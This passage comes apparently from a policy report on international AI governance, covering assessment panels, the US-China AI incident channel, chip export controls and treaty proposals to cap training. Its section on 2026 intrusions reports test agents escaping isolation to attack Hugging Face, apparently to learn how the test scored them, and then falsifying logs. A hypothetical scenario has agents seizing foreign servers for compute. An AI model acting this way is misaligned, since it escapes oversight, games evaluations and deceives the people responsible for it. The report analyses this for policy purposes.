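| Develop advanced AI together | No international project at the frontier |

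Governments have mostly taken up the least demanding functions. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but thought the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

### How scientific assessment works

The usual model for assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988. Its authors judge what the published research establishes, and the panel does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau picks the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until all of them accept it, while the authors check that it still agrees with the full report. For the 2021 volume on physical science,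 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

Having governments approve IPCC summaries sentence by sentence is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later in negotiations. Maas and Villalobos quote the IPCC's motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Its first report, in 1990, gave diplomats a common basis for the climate convention they signed in 1992, though emissions kept rising.

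The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in England in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. The writers have the final say over the text, so governments cannot veto any of it, but they don't have to accept what it says. A second edition followed in February 2026, without the backing of the United States.

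The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. Each year, they must produce a summary of the evidence to inform policy, without making policy recommendations. Their mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's first report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva that July.

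### Whether assessment can keep up

An IPCC cycle lasts five to seven years. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate holds, a report's estimate of the compute a dangerous ability requires would be 1,000 times too high after six years. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Luke Kemp and others for a major assessment every three years, with quick special reports in between. On that schedule, the estimate would still be about 30 times too high by the next major assessment, while with annual reports it would be about three times too high by the next report.

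The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was finished in early December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on tests of science and programming, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about the results before publication. He and his colleagues now publish short updates between editions.

Speed matters less for some findings than for others. A finding that current safeguards are easy to remove, or that some models can tell when someone is testing them, may stay useful long after the benchmark scores published with it are out of date.

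Access to evidence is probably the greater difficulty. Maas and Villalobos cite an objection from Joseph Bak-Coleman and others that climate scientists can measure the air, whereas AI researchers depend on companies for much of their data. American companies often hold back their best models for months, so a panel that relies on published research will describe an earlier generation of models. Maas and Villalobos also cite Huw Roberts, who adds that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, and that scientists agree much less about some of AI's risks. They warn that a panel might therefore produce open disputes instead of consensus.

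A panel that recorded the dispute accurately would still be useful to diplomats. If American and Chinese experts jointly reported that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of AI system, each government would learn that the other's advisers were worried too. This would help only if both governments took the panel seriously, and the American vote against the UN panel suggests that the United States might not.

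### The UN, the summits and the institutes

The resolution that created the UN panel also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments can use the meetings to compare policies and discuss the panel's findings, but not to adopt binding rules.

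The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 was more about economic opportunity. China signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration at New Delhi in February 2026, which was voluntary and said little about catastrophic risk. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027. The summits have kept the American and Chinese governments attending the same meetings, but the attention to extreme dangers that made the first one notable has faded.

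A smaller group, the network of national AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, does more technical work. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and they run joint tests to find out whether they get the same results from the same model. Some names have changed for political reasons. The British institute now has "security" in its name, the American one is a centre for "standards and innovation", and the network dropped "safety" from its own name in December 2025. China is not a member, so the members can agree on methods fairly easily, but their agreement does nothing to reassure China about American models or the United States about Chinese ones.

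China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report, makes the case for this. The report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, describes current governance as fragmented and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea there in July 2025 and stressed access to AI for developing countries.

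These preferences follow from each side's position. Most UN members have no frontier AI company and want a share of the technology, so China can expect support there against American export controls. The United States has the strongest companies and would be the main target of any global rule. If each power promotes the forum that suits it, the two will also compete over which forum to use.

### How Washington and Beijing came to talk

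The two governments had tried direct talks before. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people who attended a 2024 meeting in Switzerland recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024, the two presidents still agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in going further.

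Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, changed this in the spring of 2026. American officials began quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and roll them out to the world. A Chinese official could easily have read this as confirming the trap.

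Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington. When the visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

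Neither announcement explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, noted that the White House had not given a starting date or defined which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to reveal. Bessent mentioned two subjects for later talks, AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman welcomed the talks but repeated that the UN should have the central role.

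### From the November speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

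Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. In his speech, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that some bad elements needed careful watching. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But the next day he told reporters in Washington that the technology might be "too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave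 no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

Trump's statements are more consistent than they appear. He rejected rules written by a global body, and he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". This position allows a bilateral arrangement, such as the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported, but not the UN role that China prefers. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027 will also take up their time.

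### The intrusions of 2026

An AI accident has already crossed borders. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyberattack test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

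The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report summarised in October by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal with health data from Medicare, the country's public insurance scheme. Both cases involved friendly countries and an American company that could explain itself in public. If the health data had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its officials would have had to decide whether to believe the company's explanation.

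Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) shows that the company did not trace it to its agents until 20 July. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could not have told any American official that it was responsible, because it did not know.

### A hospital loses its records

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing agents, and a configuration error gives them access to the internet. Looking for more computing power, they enter the servers of a Chinese firm that supplies medical software. This is how the next hours might go:

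| Hour | What the Chinese government knows | What the US government knows | What a working channel would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | A large hospital has lost its records and is turning ambulances away | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| 6 | The intruder is using American servers and spreading | Nothing, since the company thinks its test is going normally | China sends the server addresses and asks who is using them |
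| 9 | Two more hospitals are down and a patient has died | Chinese media are reporting a cyberattack | American staff question the AI companies, and one finds its agents |
| 12 | Washington denies an attack, as it would if it had ordered one | Its own agencies did not do it | The United States names the company and says when the agents will stop |
| 14 | Advisers suspect a rehearsal for war, and the armed forces go on alert | Chinese forces are on alert for no obvious reason | The agents stop at the stated time, and Chinese engineers can see it |

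The channel starts to help at hour six, when the victim sends a question, which is too late to save the first hospital. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union kept silent for two days until Swedish monitors detected the radiation, and governments then agreed on a convention that requires early notification. In the hospital case, unlike in a nuclear accident, the country responsible may be the last to know. A channel that carries only warnings from the side that caused the accident would therefore miss cases like the one in July.

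Without the channel, American officials who see Chinese forces on alert may put their own forces on alert, which Chinese advisers would take as further evidence of a planned attack.

### Why anyone should believe the message

An attacker can use a hotline to lie, so a denial is credible only if it would be harder for a guilty government to make than for an innocent one. A government could make its denial credible by naming the servers, explaining how the agents got in and stopping them at an announced time, because an attacker who did all that would lose the operation.

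Suppose Chinese officials at first see a 40 percent chance that the attack is deliberate. They think there is an 80 percent chance that an innocent American government would send this evidence within 12 hours, and only a 10 percent chance that a guilty one would. If the evidence arrives in that time, their estimate that the attack is deliberate falls to about 8 percent. A denial alone, which either kind of government would send, leaves it at 40 percent.

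But if nothing useful arrives, the chance rises to 75 percent. Once a channel exists, silence counts as evidence against the other side, so a government that can't find out what its own companies are doing may look guilty. If the 700 agents at Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese hospital, the US government would have had nothing to send for days, and because the channel existed, China could have mistaken that silence for a sign of guilt.

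For this reason, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules at home that oblige its large AI developers to tell the government when something serious goes wrong. Washington and Beijing could then settle, probably with the help of technical staff, how grave an incident must be before one side alerts the other. This threshold matters because there are so many minor cases. The World Internet Conference report shows documented AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Triolo proposed notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would distinguish accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and would have both leaders told quickly about anything that touched nuclear command systems.

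Reporting an incident can expose sensitive information. The addresses that China sends at hour six reveal what its monitors can detect, and the American reply may describe a software flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could limit messages to what the other side needs to stop the damage, but an intelligence agency will be tempted to withhold even that.

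### Influence without compulsion

None of these bodies solves the commitment problem. A hotline lets a rising state repeat its promises, but neither a hotline nor a scientific report makes those promises more reliable.

Assessment and dialogue are more useful where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In the example from Abraham and colleagues in which acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 30, a government gains by staying slow only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. Talks that raised its confidence from 60 to 70 percent would change its choice. In their other example, the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by accelerating however confident it is that its rival will hold back. Scientific assessment could still help there by convincing both governments that the danger is greater than they thought.

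Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks that September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, and this competition complicates any talks. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence. His estimate of what the talks can achieve fits what happened in 2024, when export controls dominated the discussions. The chip rule of 16 November could have the same effect on the new talks.

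Cold War experience suggests that a simple communication link can help in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet Union had ships nearby and could check the message against what the planes did.

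But a link only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing may also leave messages on the AI channel unanswered if it regards answering as a concession. This would be less likely if technical staff used the channel every week to discuss minor incidents than if it were a telephone reserved for presidents. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other test messages around the clock, so each side knew the line worked and somebody was reading it.

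## Common standards, market access and control of chip exports

Access to markets and chips can give a government a reason to regulate its own AI companies, which a hotline does not. A group of states can agree on a standard for AI and trade freely only with countries that meet it, so that a country with weak rules loses customers or suppliers. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, but it has not offered to end the restrictions if China meets a standard.

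### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. National regulators would license and inspect AI companies. The organization would check whether each regulator had the laws, staff and powers that the common standard required, and whether it used them.

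Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Applying these bans could be a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access.

If AI companies in an uncertified country could earn $2 billion a year in certified markets, and proper regulation would cost them $500 million a year, their government would have a good reason to regulate them. It would have much less reason if the country exported little, or if the government expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage worth more than any market.

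Fear of exposing military secrets has blocked many arms control agreements. Certification reduces this problem because auditors question a civilian regulator, which reveals little about military secrets. But it covers only civilian AI, so it could make accidents and misuse less likely without easing China's worries about the Pentagon's use of AI. A government could also hide a company's dangerous project from auditors who never visit the company.

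### How audits of aviation and banking work

One model for this proposal is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards for air travel. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines, rather than examining every aircraft.

In 2015, ICAO auditors found serious faults in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening routes there. ICAO itself did not ground any airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017.

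The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, does similar work on money laundering. Experts from other countries assess whether a country's laws meet FATF's 40 recommendations and whether they work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and foreign banks then check customers from those countries more closely or avoid them. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since countries with weak controls often have other problems that worry investors.

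FATF has treated the United States more leniently than weaker countries. In 2016, it gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not put it on the list. An AI organisation would also find it hard to penalise the United States, because the country has the companies that most need auditing and the market whose loss would hurt others most.

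Both systems also rely on checkpoints. A plane has to land at a foreign airport, and a payment usually has to pass through a foreign bank. But an AI service can reach its customers over the internet, and a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design a pair of shoes. Chips are easier to stop at a border, so several proposals concentrate on them.

### Clubs that share chips

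In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits. They would also coordinate export controls so that countries outside the club could not undercut its rules.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield thinks such an agreement would suit chips better than nuclear goods. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain. He concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms or training spread over many sites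 make large concentrations of chips less important.

The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose has the narrower aim of keeping military AI recognisable. Kreps and colleagues explain in their edited volume that companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for products that meet the standards, help with the cost of compliance and shut other companies out of valuable markets. However, leading companies might write the standards to keep out competitors. The cartel would also need Chinese members to be of much use, since a purely Western one would not make Chinese military AI recognisable.

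| Arrangement | How to get access | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Regulate AI well enough to pass an audit | Export markets and possibly chips |
| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI and join the export controls | Chips and shared benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Have a certified system of regulation | Imports of advanced chips |
| Cartel of states and companies | Keep military AI distinguishable | Government contracts and markets |
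| US controls on China | Have no headquarters or parent company in China | The best chips, bought or rented |

A Chinese company cannot meet the US condition for chip exports by testing its models more carefully. The US controls may slow a rival down, but unlike the proposed clubs, they give it no incentive to be safer.

### The American controls and the November rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls on chip exports in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

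President Trump loosened US controls on chip exports to China in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship to China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25 percent tariff. The United States never approved sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

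Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, without bringing them into China. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop this. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*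 (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

Frontier AI needs far more than 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 calculations, less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold for high-impact models. A company could not avoid the limit by renting 750 chips at each of several linked sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. But it might still use unconnected sites to run finished models for its customers.

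Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend products or content to users, as online shops and social media do.

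BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips, because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China. It will review applications for data centres case by case, so it could in principle approve some Chinese rentals on condition that the customer meets safety standards. That would make the rule more like the proposed clubs.

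### How Beijing responded

China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted with its rule on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Both ministries complained that it departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed.

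A week later, China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. In December 2024 it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to earlier chip controls, but it suspended the ban as part of the trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, but China extended it to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, so it can restrict access too. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, described the policy as patience and said China might still act later.

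China has also been turning down some of the chips it is allowed to buy. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned to run Nvidia six days later, so the halt may not last.

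### What CoCom achieved

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a similar policy through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and which eventually had 17 members. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, and a member usually needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country. CoCom had no founding treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

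Enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s, the Norwegian company Kongsberg and a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members also disagreed about how strict to be. Controls on China were tighter than those on the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain abandoned the extra restrictions because it wanted more trade with China.

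Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, and Soviet engineers spent much of their effort copying American designs. But central planning also held the industry back, and historians can't easily separate its effects from those of the CoCom embargo. The embargo shows that allies can maintain export controls for decades, but not how much of a lead the controls give them.

The United States has less help with chip controls than it had in CoCom. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but Washington largely decides the chip controls by itself and applies them to foreign companies. This lets it act faster than CoCom could, but it also gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts and allied governments less of a stake in the policy. China is much more important to Western economies than the Soviet Union was, so restricting sales to it is more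 expensive and it has more ways to retaliate.

### How well the controls work

The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to get compute. American laboratories have about 16 times as much, and in 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not money. The controls have had less effect on Chinese models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it claimed could rival the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Gomes rightly concludes that export controls alone cannot prevent the emergence of highly capable models, but a state can still gain from slowing its rival down.

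The November rule could have a larger effect than smuggling cases. The think tank IFP had forecast that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If rentals provided a third of China's compute today and all of them ended, the American compute advantage over China would rise from 16-fold to 24-fold.

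IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly three months, and going from a sixteenfold to a 24-fold advantage would add about two months. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese companies would probably replace some of the lost chips and distillation would still help them catch up. This rough calculation suggests that even strict enforcement would lengthen the lead by only weeks or a few months.

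Evidence that a longer lead makes AI safer is much harder to find. The shorter testing periods that Brundage describes came more than two years after the main controls took effect. A larger lead over China does little to relieve the pressure American companies put on each other, unless the US government makes them use that lead for safety.

### Whether denial calms or sharpens rivalry

Supporters of denial want to preserve the American lead. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule partly for this reason. A longer lead could also help keep the peace. In the earlier example, the leading state attacks to stop its rival from catching up, because its chance of winning a war would otherwise fall from 0.9 to 0.5. If chip controls slowed the rival enough that the leader's chance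 fell only to 0.8, waiting could be worth 1.7 to the leader, as much as attacking.

The weaker state may not have a reason to attack either. If controls only slow its rise, it will still be stronger next year than today. But if it expects to fall further behind for good, it may prefer to fight early, or at least take greater risks in a crisis. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had enough in reserve for perhaps two years. Japanese leaders could see their position getting weaker every month, and they attacked in December.

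Denial can also undermine the safety it is meant to provide. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a capability gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 40 percent chance of disaster. If chip controls widen the gap to 0.4 and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 20 percent. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance rises to 50 percent. Denial makes this race safer only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

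Taiwan adds another risk. A war that destroyed Taiwanese chip factories would hurt any country that buys its best chips from them. Denying China these chips reduces what it would lose from such a war, while the United States would still lose its main supplier. American controls will also become less useful as a threat or bargaining tool as China builds its own supply chain. China was subsidising its chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a firm reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

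So far, China's response gives little sign that chip controls will lead to war. China has threatened countermeasures, protected the truce and kept talking. This restraint could end if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon give the United States a decisive advantage and that no concession would restore their access. The United States could reduce that danger by stating what China would have to do to regain some access and keeping the offer open while China complied. Frequent changes in US policy make such an offer hard to believe. Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, then restricted rentals 11 months later.

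### Countries caught in between

Access rules also affect countries that are not in the race. Gomes cites research from 2024 that found public cloud services with advanced chips in only 30 countries. The United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Most other governments therefore can't train a frontier model, whatever safety rules they adopt. A club that required these governments to pay for audits but gave them few chips in return would look like a way to protect the leading countries' position.

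The November rule gives these countries even less say. Malaysia and Brazil need licences because smugglers might operate there, and the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure can work. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. But a government that regulates only to keep its suppliers has reason to switch to Chinese chips once they are good enough.

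Gomes also warns that bans can make activity harder to monitor. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad leaves records with the data centre, which can cut off its access. If the company uses smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead, foreign governments will know less about what it is doing. Monitored rentals might therefore be safer than a complete ban, provided the monitoring could detect dangerous training. Without such monitoring, rentals would mainly help China catch up.

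### Models that anyone can download

A club can refuse to sell chips to a country, but it can't stop people there from downloading a published model. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people could run smaller ones on ordinary computers. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford estimate cited by Gomes.

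Published models weaken certification because users in uncertified countries can get models from certified ones, and companies in certified countries can download models from places with looser rules. To prevent this, members would have to stop their own companies from publishing dangerous models and from using foreign ones. Many countries would object, because published models are the cheapest way for them to adapt AI to their own languages and institutions. If only some exporters joined, the others could attract users by continuing to publish.

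The United States has moved away from controlling models themselves. The November rule formally removed a Biden-era export control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The government had never enforced that control, which did not apply to published models.

Chip controls still matter after a model is public, because running many copies of a large model takes many chips. A country with few chips might use a downloaded model to help its engineers but be unable to run thousands of automated researchers. Controls can therefore continue to limit the scale of a state's AI use after it has acquired the underlying capability. They offer much less protection against a small group that needs only one copy to plan an attack.

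## Agreements to limit or pause development

Chip controls hold back some countries but leave the strongest ones free to build what they like. Several proposals would also bind the United States and China, either by requiring their largest AI projects to pass inspections or by stopping those projects for years.

### Four kinds of limit

A cap on training compute forbids training a model with more than a set number of calculations. The rule is easy to state because developers can estimate how many calculations a model will need before they start training it. But a cap does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of calculations.

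A ban on certain capabilities aims more directly at the danger. Finke gives the example of AI that can copy itself without help. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The first sign of a violation might therefore be a dangerous model that already exists. A ban on research covers the work that makes AI more capable, including the better algorithms that a compute cap would miss.

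Governments could also agree to slow development, for instance by capping training compute and raising the cap on a schedule. If the cap started at 10^26 calculations and doubled every year, developers could use eight times as much compute after three years. Without a cap, they would use 64 to 125 times as much if training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

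A full pause stops the development of more capable general-purpose models altogether. It need not switch off the models people already use.

### An agency that inspects large projects

Belfield's International AI Agency would slow companies down only if they were careless. Like the IAEA, it would aim both to promote the technology and to make sure that nobody develops it unsafely or insecurely. It would set standards, monitor large projects, and help countries get access to AI.

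The agency's rules would apply to training runs above a threshold. When Belfield wrote in 2024, several governments were using or considering 10^26 calculations, and he expected the threshold to rise so that it covered only a few models. A developer planning a larger run would have to notify its government, submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. The agency would align these national rules and check that companies followed them. It would therefore examine companies and data centres, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would audit national regulators.

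Belfield envisages five phases. National AI safety institutes first test new models, then collaborate more closely, and governments agree on common standards at the AI summits. The agency then starts to monitor compliance, partly by remote technical means, and finally tries out inspections of data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could check a random sample of chips only for tampering with the monitoring equipment. A country that failed to comply would lose access to advanced chips under the Secure Chips Agreement.

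Belfield would like all the main AI countries to join but thinks a group of US allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger about export controls, and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency might make American companies more careful, but it would give Beijing no information it could rely on and Chinese companies no reason to slow down.

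### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, start from the view that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that researchers will probably not find out in time. They have written the text of an agreement that would halt progress toward it, for decades if necessary. These are its limits on training:

| Size of training run, in calculations | Rule |
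|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval, monitoring and listed techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are far below the current frontier. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, or 20 times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and better algorithms will let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model.

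Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 calculations and four years to perform 10^24, so anyone breaking the agreement would have to link many small clusters together.

The draft also restricts research on more capable general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on anything that would make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they expect better algorithms to undermine the cap otherwise. They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth of progress by itself. To check on research, officials would interview scientists and protect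 whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

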